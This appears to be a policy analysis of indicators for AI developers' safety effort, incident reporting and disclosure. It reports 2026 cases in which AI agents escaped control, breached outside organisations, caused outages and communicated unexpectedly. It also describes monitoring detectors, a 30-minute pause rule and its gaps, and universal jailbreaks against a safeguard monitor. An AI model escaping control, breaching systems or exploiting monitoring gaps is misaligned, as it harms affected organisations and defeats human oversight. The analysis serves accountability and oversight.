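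**Time from detection to notification** measures how quickly a developer tells the affected organisation about an incident it has detected. The organisation can't protect itself until it is told, and slow notification, unlike slow detection, is mostly a choice. A developer can make this interval look shorter by counting an incident as detected only once its investigation is complete. The log should therefore include the time of the first alert as well as that of the final conclusion.

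**Near misses per serious event** can indicate how thoroughly a developer logs near misses, which are easy to ignore, because serious events are hard to hide. Suppose A and B truly have 20 near misses for every serious event, and every serious event becomes known. If A logs 72% of its near misses and B logs 10%, A will report about 14 per serious event and B will report 2. This ranks the two companies correctly, whereas the simple count ranked them the wrong way round. A high ratio is therefore a good sign, even though near misses may look like failures. However, nobody knows the true ratio for AI, and it may well differ between companies. A developer could also raise its ratio by logging trivial events as near misses, so an assessor would have to read a sample of the logged events.

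**The share of incidents first found by outsiders** indicates how much the developer's own monitoring misses. If we also know how many of the outsiders' finds were already in the developer's log, we can make a second estimate of the true number of incidents using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose outside researchers independently find 20 incidents at B, and 2 of them were already in B's log. If the 20 are a fair sample, B's log contains about 10% of all its incidents, which agrees with the staged test. In practice they won't be a fair sample, because outsiders can see an agent's posts on a public website but not its behaviour inside the company's own network. The share also rises when outsiders search harder, so it is better to compare developers that have attracted similar scrutiny.

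### What the dates from 2026 show

Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had got into other organisations' systems. The dates for three sets of disclosures are known well enough to apply the timing indicators.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer identified it | Who disclosed it, and when | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 9 days from start to identification |
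| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI's agent) | 18 June | August | OpenAI notified the government, 10 September | 84 days from event to notification |
| Breaches during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | From April | Three by 30 July, in a review of old test runs | Anthropic, 30 July (three) and early September (a fourth) | At least 91 days from the earliest event to disclosure |

Ranking the incidents by the last column would be a mistake. The Hugging Face incident has the shortest interval mainly because the victim noticed the attack. According to KQED, the company noticed and stopped it without outside help, several days before OpenAI realised that its own tests were the source. On the share first found by outsiders, this is the worst result of the three. We can't know how long OpenAI would have taken if Hugging Face had been less attentive, as the next victim may be.

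*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them in the weeks before the breach. OpenAI's August technical report lists unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July. If the company had logged these as near misses and followed them up, it might have prevented the breach. These events also make the time to detection harder to define, since it is around two months rather than nine days if counted from the agents' behaviour in May.

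OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI also published the technical report and commissioned an independent one.

The 84 days for the Medicare portal consist of two delays with different causes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI identified the breach in August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face incident. Detection therefore took between 44 and 74 days. OpenAI then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government, which is harder to excuse. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also objected that OpenAI sent the notice by email to a public mailbox. If an indicator recorded only "notified on 10 September", OpenAI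 would get full credit even though the right person might not have read the email for a week.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledged that the company "should have been a lot faster". He added that some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to hear as soon as the company knows anything. Satisfying both is difficult, since a developer that sends a notice after every alert will raise many false alarms, but it could send a short notice at once and the analysis later. Lehane said OpenAI now contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is confident about an incident, though he didn't commit to a deadline.

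Anthropic's three cases from July look better on who found them but worse on how long they took to be reported. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company found them itself by reviewing its test runs, but that the earliest dated from April. Anthropic attributed them to misconfigured evaluations. At the end of August it wrote that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Reuters reported the fourth case in September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, so Anthropic isn't the only company with delays this long.

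We know about both of the long intervals in the table because the developer searched its old records. A developer that hasn't searched has no such intervals to report, but it may still have had such incidents.

### Deadlines for the easy cases

In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, which it defines as behaviour that doesn't match a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee may flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to investigate. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, with no fixed timetable for complex cases.

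These targets are an improvement on having none, and allowing more time for complex cases is sensible in part, because they do take longer. But the targets' value depends on which cases count as complex. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone into the track for large investigations. The company could therefore meet all its deadlines in a year that included a similar breach and a disclosure six months late. To use the framework as an indicator, an outsider would need to know how many cases OpenAI put in each track and how long the complex ones took.

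OpenAI released six reports along with the framework, the earliest about a case from October 2025. The company warned that the reports describe individual instances and aren't evidence of how often its models misbehave. That warning is correct, and it applies to low numbers as well as high ones, because a developer that publishes six reports could have had only six incidents or hundreds more.

### California's suit over "over 80" incidents

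On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, misled the public about this, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the Hugging Face attack. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. No court has tested these allegations.

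OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports a fuller statement, in which he said that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He added that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

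Even if the figure of 80 is right, it is hard to say how bad it is, because, as the formula shows, the count depends on how thoroughly a developer searches as well as on how many incidents occurred. OpenAI is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and has said the work will take months. It had notified more than 100 organisations when The Standard published *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. (That number isn't comparable with the 80, since one incident can affect several organisations and some may affect none.) The incident count will probably rise as the search continues, even if OpenAI's agents never misbehave again. A competitor that had the same number of incidents but didn't look for them would have a lower count and would not yet have been sued. To this extent, OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is reasonable.

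The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Outsiders could calculate most of the indicators described above if they knew when each of the 80 incidents occurred, when it was detected and how severe it was. Without those details, they can't tell whether most of the incidents involved agents that staff stopped within minutes or agents that ran unnoticed for weeks. OpenAI says it has engaged with the state, but the state says it has received little beyond public material and redacted messages.

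### What makes people report honestly

The suit also shows a conflict that older industries have faced. A company that searches hard for its own incidents and admits to them gives prosecutors evidence, and other developers will have noticed. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, health care and pesticides, for lessons AI could borrow. They distinguish systems meant for learning from systems meant to hold companies responsible, and found that few are meant to do both. The two aims require opposite designs, because people tend to stop reporting voluntarily to an agency that can fine them for what they report.

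Aviation separates the two aims by sending the reports to a different agency. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates American airlines, but NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System on its behalf. NASA cannot punish airlines, and it can guarantee reporters anonymity and offer them some protection from liability. Wei and Heim call this the gold standard for voluntary reporting systems run outside a regulator. They add that keeping the regulator out also helps because a regulator may prefer not to receive reports that make its own supervision look bad.

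Regulators still have a role. They usually run the mandatory reporting systems in the nine industries, and reports from the public to regulators have improved product safety, especially when regulators can act on them. So penalties may still have a place. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable may need separate systems, such as a confidential channel for employees alongside mandatory reporting by companies.

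Having several channels also brings more incidents to light. In a longer version of the study, Wei and Heim (2025) cite research estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that someone else had also filed. The agency runs at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. An AI developer could similarly take reports from its researchers, its security staff, its customers and the owners of websites that its agents visit. Wei and Heim found that not all developers had a channel for users or the public to report harm.

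Wei and Heim selected industries with well-established reporting, so they didn't compare them with industries where similar systems failed. They also didn't measure how much each feature contributes. An agent that quietly copies a file may go unnoticed, whereas a bird strike leaves a mark on the aircraft. I expect protection from blame to raise the share of detected incidents that people report, but it can't do much about incidents that nobody detects.

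Protecting employees who report incidents is also different from protecting the company. A developer can promise not to punish staff for reporting, and a regulator can still hold the developer responsible for what it failed to prevent. A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA is usually reporting his own. But an engineer who notices a runaway agent at an AI developer may be reporting a decision her managers made, so she is likely to fear her employer most. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If that is true, the company's rule that any employee may flag an incident would be less effective than it appears.

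For the company itself, the decision to report is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that admitting an incident costs $F$ in fines and bad publicity, that concealing it costs $H$ if it comes out, and that it comes out with probability $q$. A company that cares only about money will report when

$$F < qH$$

If admitting an incident costs a company 1 million dollars ($F$) and outsiders discover one concealed incident in ten ($q$), discovered concealment has to cost more than 10 million ($H$) before reporting is the less expensive choice. A government can lower $F$ by reducing penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly, or raise $H$ by punishing concealment much more than the incident itself. Outside evaluators can raise $q$. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will see flagged behaviours and records of interventions under the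 agreements OpenAI announced in November. If Apollo can compare those records with the incident log, it will be able to count the cases that OpenAI's systems flagged and its staff never logged, but not the cases that the systems missed.

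## What do figures on compute, staff and monitoring show about safety effort?

Safety work uses computing power (compute), staff and money, and large totals for these are hard to fake. A developer can write up a test that nobody ran, but running ten thousand chips for a month leaves electricity bills and scheduling records, and two hundred researchers appear on a payroll. An auditor with access to those records can check the totals.

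Figures on inputs such as compute and staff reveal little about the quality of safety work, since a team can use a year's compute on badly designed experiments. The figures also depend on what the developer counts as safety work. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests would usually count, but the same training may also teach it to follow instructions, which makes it a better product. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute, of which 3 go to research on controlling future models, 5 to dangerous-capability tests and 12 to this mixed training. It could report a safety share of 3%, 8% or 20% without stating anything false.

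The compute that managers set aside for safety is also different from the compute that researchers use. In Donabedian's terms, the first is structure and the second is process.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

OpenAI ran into all of these problems with a promise it made in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. It called the team its chief bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute, and said the new work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safe.

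Ten months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published in Fortune, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen sources who said the team's share of the company's quarterly compute budget had never been close to 20%. They also said that managers routinely rejected the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets.

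The sources were anonymous, and people who work on a team usually think it deserves more. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. This is fairly strong evidence that the team got little compute, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and the announcement never said that the whole 20% would go to one team.

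### Twenty per cent of what?

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

The differences are large because AI companies keep buying chips. For example, a developer's fleet might provide 100 units of compute in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth, for a total of 1,500. "Secured to date" would then refer to the first year's 100 units.

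| What the pledge means | Units for safety in years 1 to 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the first year's fleet, every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the first year's fleet, every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the first year's fleet for three years, then 17% | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of each year's fleet | 20, 40, 80, 160 | 300 | 20% |

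The most generous interpretation gives safety researchers 15 times as much compute as the least generous. The gap also widens with growth. If the fleet grows by a factor $g$ each year, then 20% of the first year's fleet, every year, comes to this share of the four-year total:

$$\frac{4 \times 0.20}{1 + g + g^2 + g^3}$$

With no growth ($g = 1$) the share is 20%, so it makes no difference whether the pledge refers to the first year's fleet or the current one. The share is 5.3% if the fleet doubles every year and 2% if it triples. OpenAI's real growth is hard to convert into these units, but it has been large. In a letter to the company, Senator Elizabeth Warren put its later commitments at roughly 1.4 trillion dollars over eight years, including at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia.

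The timing matters as well. Under the third row of the table, a team that had received 1% by the end of the first year would be exactly on schedule. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the Superalignment team's share at 1 to 2% of compute. If that is right, the team got very little, but an outsider looking at this figure in 2024 couldn't have told a broken promise from a back-loaded one. (The summary also doesn't specify 1 to 2% of what.)

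### OpenAI's later account

Readers soon began to lose track of what OpenAI's 20% was a percentage of. The South China Morning Post reported in 2023 that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which leaves out "to date" and could easily be read as including future purchases. In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking to do so and, if it didn't plan to, what percentage it was dedicating instead.

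Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that he said the company would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Bloomberg's summary omits that his letter still tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the promise in a post that NDTV reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI had said in July 2023 that at least 20% of its compute would go "to safety efforts across the entire company".

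OpenAI can reasonably argue that the compute was not meant for one team alone, because its 2023 announcement dedicated the compute to a problem that the company expected many teams to work on. A company might also sensibly hold back most of a four-year budget until researchers know which experiments are worth running at scale.

Its case is weaker on what the compute was for. "Safety efforts across the entire company" is much broader than the alignment of superintelligence, and the announcement had described work on current products as separate. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute already spends 12 on making its products safe. It has to find another 20 units if the pledge covers only new work on superintelligence, but only 8 more if the pledge covers all safety efforts.

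Altman's wording is also more demanding than the original in one respect, because without the words "secured to date" it sounds like 20% of all OpenAI's compute. Neither his post nor Kwon's letter, as Bloomberg reported it, gave the amount of compute the company had put toward the commitment so far. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by promising a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter for a named type of research and publishing the number its researchers used.

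### Five metrics from research on automation

Companies could report their inputs in a more standard form. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI systems are taking over AI research and whether humans can still oversee it. Five of these relate to safety effort. The paper rates how feasible each would be to collect but doesn't estimate the cost.

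| Metric | What the developer records | Effort to collect | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute distribution | Compute used for each stage of research, training and deployment | Fairly low, since companies already track compute to control costs | Governments, in confidence; outside groups can make rough public estimates |
| Researcher headcount | Number and seniority of researchers on each team | Fairly low, since personnel departments hold the records | Company leadership; outside groups can estimate it from sources such as LinkedIn |
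| Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI tools speed up their work | Low, apart from keeping response rates up | Company leadership; the answers are not very sensitive, so companies can share them |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated work, and whether a human had reviewed it | High, since staff must define defects and label which work is AI-generated | Company leadership, and possibly auditors or selected officials |
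| Subversion incidents | Cases in which an AI system tried to undermine research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment | Fairly high, since detection takes engineering work and compute | Governments, in confidence |

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the more sensitive metrics confidentially and perhaps combine them into industry totals. Compute is one such metric, because rivals could learn from a detailed breakdown how a company does its research. In 2024, many developers stopped disclosing even the compute they used for the first stage of training.

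The compute metric wouldn't settle an argument like the one over OpenAI's pledge, because it has no category for safety. It divides compute into training, evaluation, experimentation, internal use and customer use. Evaluation comes closest to safety, but it would presumably include ordinary capability tests, and safety experiments would be counted with all other experiments. A developer could label the safety jobs on its cluster, but someone would have to decide how to label training that serves both safety and other purposes.

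Headcount is easier to divide, because Chan and colleagues want it split by team and exclude staff who build products or work in sales, marketing and law. But a headcount becomes harder to interpret when researchers do much of their work with AI tools, and the surveys can help with this. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 400 who work on making models more capable, so safety makes up 20% of its research staff. If AI tools double the output of the second group but raise that of the safety researchers by only a fifth, safety's share of the work falls to

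$$\frac{100 \times 1.2}{100 \times 1.2 + 400 \times 2} \approx 13\%$$

The company hasn't moved or dismissed anyone, so the headcount alone would show no change. But this correction relies on people's impressions, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may overestimate a new tool's benefit while it is a novelty and underestimate it once they are used to it. Such errors probably wouldn't erase a difference as large as the one in the example, but a difference of a few percentage points wouldn't mean much.

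Oversight retrospectives are the most expensive of the five and probably the most informative, because they give some indication of how well people did the work. A developer takes a random sample of AI-generated output, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how an AI system monitored a training run. For each item, the developer records who reviewed it and how, what defects it had, how serious they were and when someone found them. Suppose a sample has 50 known defects and reviewers caught 40 of them, or 80%, before the work went into use. If another 10 defects are still undiscovered, the true figure is 40 out of 60, or 67%. A recent sample will therefore tend to overstate the share that reviewers caught, so the developer should recalculate it after six months or a year.

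A count of subversion incidents is as ambiguous as any other incident count. Chan and colleagues also want a record of how each incident was detected and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. These details would be more useful than the total.

Companies would collect most of these figures themselves. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the figures hard to verify, and that a company might understate how much it has automated because it fears government intervention. They suggest having independent groups corroborate the figures, or hiring an outside organisation to collect them by a standard method. They add that comparisons between companies could be misleading without standard definitions.

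### The monitoring figures OpenAI published

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI released unusually specific figures on how it monitors its own models during research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that examine a model's internal activity at every step as it produces text. The detectors pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which check the model's reasoning and actions for problems such as unauthorised access or data theft.

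Monitoring is now compulsory whenever OpenAI evaluates a model that can use tools or trains one by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Tools include web browsers and programs that run code. The rule applies to models at least as capable as Sol, one of OpenAI's recent models. For Astra, a newer model that OpenAI thought might have reached its "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks, the rule covers all use with tools. Previously, OpenAI concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and didn't monitor every run in which a model had tools.

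The second is a time limit. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing when in doubt is the right default. But OpenAI has a separate target of 30 minutes for issuing the alert after the monitoring system first detects the activity. A model could therefore run for an hour after detection without anyone missing a target, and for longer in total if detection was slow. The pause also depends on people doing what OpenAI expects. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the process as "immediately halted" at the deadline, which is stronger than what OpenAI wrote.

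The third figure is the compute that monitoring uses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors (running a model, as opposed to training it), and that this overhead varies a lot between kinds of work. The figure is unrelated to the 20% from 2023, but eWeek dropped its denominator just as quickly, describing it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. Even if a cluster ran only monitored inference, monitoring would take up a sixth of it, or 20 units out of every 120. As a share of everything OpenAI runs, the overhead could be far lower. If the company monitors half of its total compute, the overhead is 10% of that total, and if it monitors a twentieth, the overhead is 1%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI didn't say what share of its compute it monitors.

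The overhead is still decent evidence of effort, because a company wouldn't lightly give up that much compute. But it is poor evidence of quality, because the reported overhead falls both when a developer finds a detector that works just as well with less compute and when it quietly examines less. Monitoring also raises the classification problem again. It would count towards 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company", as Altman put it in 2024, but it is much harder to count as the research on superintelligence that OpenAI announced in 2023.

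The overhead doesn't include the training time OpenAI lost. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the figures. Lost training time is also an input to safety, and it may be the biggest sacrifice for a company racing its competitors.

### Figures that would show whether monitoring works

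The August figures describe a rule, a deadline and a cost. Outsiders would need figures on what happened afterwards to find out whether OpenAI follows the rule and meets the deadline.

Developers should report monitoring coverage first, both as a share of the hours their rules require them to monitor and as a share of all hours. Suppose a developer's models spend 1,000,000 hours working with tools in one month, its rules require monitoring for 600,000 of those hours, and it monitors 570,000. It has covered 95% of the required hours but only 57% of all hours. The first percentage shows whether staff follow the policy, and the second shows how much the policy leaves out. A developer that reported only the first could raise it by narrowing the rules.

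A developer could also report the share of alerts that staff resolve in time, but it would have to define "resolved". Say the same developer has 200 top-priority alerts in the month. Staff establish within 30 minutes that 170 are false alarms. Of the other 30, they pause 24 and let 6 continue. If only a cleared alarm counts as resolved, the figure is 85%. If a pause counts too, as it should under OpenAI's rule, the figure is 97%. The most important result is missing from both figures: staff ignored the rule in 6 of the 30 cases that required a pause, or 20%. The developer should report those 30 cases separately because they are the ones in which following the rule disrupts the company's work.

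A deadline also pressures staff to clear alerts, because clearing one lets the work go on. A second team could re-examine a random sample of the cleared alerts without a time limit. If it checked 50 of the 170 and 2 had been real, the best estimate for the month would be about 7 wrongly cleared alerts, though with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to about 23. It would also help to know how many alerts each person on duty handles, particularly at night, because a team can report a respectable average while clearing 95% of its alerts on time by day and only 60% at three in the morning.

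None of these figures covers what the monitoring never flagged. To measure that, the developer would have to publish the share of staged incidents its system caught and how long each ran before the alert. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the groups that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. If these groups can see the alert records, they could calculate most of these percentages.

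## What must be disclosed for outsiders to use an indicator?

An outsider can use an indicator only if the developer also discloses what went into it and what came out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with a programming model in February, reports that testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of the model's safeguards, an automated monitor meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. The number sounds reassuring, but the testers were working with earlier models, not the one OpenAI released. They found six universal jailbreaks (tricks that reliably get forbidden answers out of a model) and another 132 cases in which the monitor should have blocked something and didn't. UK AISI, testing separately, built a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. (AISI's trick needed repeated attempts, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.)

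OpenAI put all of this in the same document. A developer that only wanted to look good could have stopped after the hours.

### Would developers publish the figures anyway?

Developers would arguably disclose information even without a law. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981 about sellers who know more than their customers about the quality of what they sell.

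Suppose developers' true coverage of pre-launch testing is spread evenly between 0 and 100%, each developer knows its own figure, and customers pay more for higher coverage. If no developer publishes its figure, customers assume the average, 50%. A developer with 80% coverage would earn more by publishing, as would every other developer above 50%. Once they publish, customers can infer that the remaining developers average 25%, so those between 25% and 50% gain by publishing too. The average of the rest drops to 12.5%, and the process repeats until every developer above 0% has published and customers assume that any silent developer has 0% coverage.

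This works only under certain conditions, and AI developers meet few of them.

Publishing has to be cheap. Say it costs a developer as much as losing $c$ percentage points of coverage in its customers' eyes. The developer at the cutoff $t$ is indifferent between publishing, which is worth $t - c$, and hiding among the developers below it, who average $t/2$:

$$t - c = \frac{t}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = 2c$$

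If publishing sets a developer back by 10 points, those with less than 20% coverage stay silent. At 30 points, everyone below 60% does, and at 50 points nobody publishes. Counting tested releases takes little work, but publishing information can hurt the developer. A rival may learn something from a compute breakdown, and an incident log may end up as evidence in a suit like California's against OpenAI.

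Customers also have to know that the developer has the figure. Let $q$ be the share of developers that never calculated their coverage and so have nothing to publish. If publishing is free, the others hide whenever their coverage is below the average of the whole silent group, and the cutoff works out at

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{q}}{1+\sqrt{q}}$$

If a quarter of developers never calculated the figure, a developer whose figure is below about 33% can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. This also gives a developer that expects a bad figure a reason not to calculate it.

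This argument assumes that sellers can stay silent but can't lie. But an AI developer's customers mostly can't check its figures, and the developer can raise its reported coverage just by changing which releases count. SB-53 helps a little by prohibiting large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own frameworks, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

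Everyone also has to agree on whether a higher number is better or worse. They agree that higher coverage is better, but they don't agree on how to read incident counts, so a developer may withhold its count simply because it expects people to misread it.

Finally, customers have to care about disclosure. A company choosing a programming model may look at speed and price and never ask how many releases the developer tested. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would also fall on people who never bought it, so they can't respond to missing disclosures by switching to another developer.

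So I expect secrecy to unravel only partly, and mainly for documents that readers have learned to look for. People noticed the missing system cards in 2025 because other launches had come with one. No developer is expected to publish the share of alerts it resolves within 30 minutes, so readers don't notice when that figure is missing.

### Who receives the figure

Even when a developer does report a figure, the choice of recipient affects how useful it is.

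| Channel | Main advantage | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Public report | Anyone can compare it with other evidence and with other companies | Details that would help attackers or rivals, and some candour |
| Confidential report to a regulator | The developer can hand over raw logs and exact amounts | The public can't tell whether the regulator reads the report or acts on it |
| Industry-wide aggregate | Shows trends without exposing any one company | Which company is responsible |
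| Report to other developers | Experts who can fix the same flaw hear about it quickly | Customers and the public learn nothing |

Aggregates across developers lose the most information needed for verification. If five developers log 2, 2, 3, 3 and 40 incidents, the published total is 50 and the average is 10, which describes none of them. Aggregates also provide weak anonymity in a small industry. If the total covers only two developers, each can subtract its own number to find the other's.

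*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give details of how they train current and upcoming models only to governments, but report test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards to other developers and independent experts as well. The proposal covers how developers work, including cases in which a company's internal procedures failed or in which it never adopted them. Figures on how often that happens would be process indicators, and companies rarely volunteer them.

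Under the same proposal, a developer receives reports from its rivals only if it contributes its own. This gives reluctant companies a reason to join, but a company could contribute trivial incidents and receive useful ones. Separating safety information from commercially sensitive information is also difficult. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, acknowledge that a new alignment technique can be both a safety measure and a commercial advantage, in which case it isn't clear whether rivals should see it.

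These channels are still rare. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how well 24 countries are prepared for risks from advanced AI and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Should the figures stay confidential?

The security argument for confidentiality is serious. OpenAI published only a summary of its report on GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards because the full version contained details that could help attackers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB-53, 2025) keeps incident reports out of public records for a similar reason, that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

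Knowing how often a safeguard fails is much less useful to an attacker than knowing how to defeat it. OpenAI disclosed that its monitor caught 77.8% of dangerous user prompts in a deliberately difficult test set. An attacker learns from this that repeated attempts may succeed, but not which prompts got through. Most process indicators are rates of this kind, and developers could publish them while keeping the underlying cases confidential.

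Trade secrets are the second concern. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires companies to reveal their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". That argument is reasonable for a dataset, and probably for a detailed compute breakdown too. It is much weaker for the share of releases a company tested, since a competitor can't build a better model by learning that the figure was 85%. The full list of releases used to calculate that share is more sensitive, because it would reveal models the company uses only internally. A developer could publish the percentage and show the list to a regulator.

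Aviation has a confidential reporting channel so that people will report candidly. Candour is the best argument for having such a channel, but it does not justify keeping everything confidential, because a company can publish how quickly it detects incidents without publishing what each engineer wrote.

How useful a confidential report is also depends on its recipient. Kolt and colleagues want the government body that receives it to be able to protect the information, understand it, act on it and stay impartial, and they admit that governments will need time and talent to develop these abilities. Outsiders also can't see when the recipient fails to act on a report.

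SB-53 contains a decent compromise for public documents. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without exposing what the redaction protects. An investigator who later becomes suspicious can ask for the missing parts.

### What four regimes require

The European Union, the G7 and two American states have each set up a way for developers to report on their safety work.

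| Regime | Who reports, and to whom | What, and when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB-53 | Large developers, to the public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | Framework, reviewed yearly; a report with each new frontier model; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, to the public and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Framework; safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
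| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most capable models, to the European Commission's AI Office | Framework; a report on each model by the time it goes on the market; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None in the code; under the EU's AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Any developer that volunteers, to the OECD, which publishes the answers | A questionnaire, with yearly updates | None |

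California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. For each new model, these companies must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

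In the bill's findings, the California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the bill doesn't prescribe any standard figure. A developer can satisfy the requirement on outside evaluators with one sentence, and it can set a different "reasonable schedule" for its summaries of internal use. A legislative analysis lists late changes that weakened the bill. The legislature made the internal-use assessments confidential, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the heavier duties.

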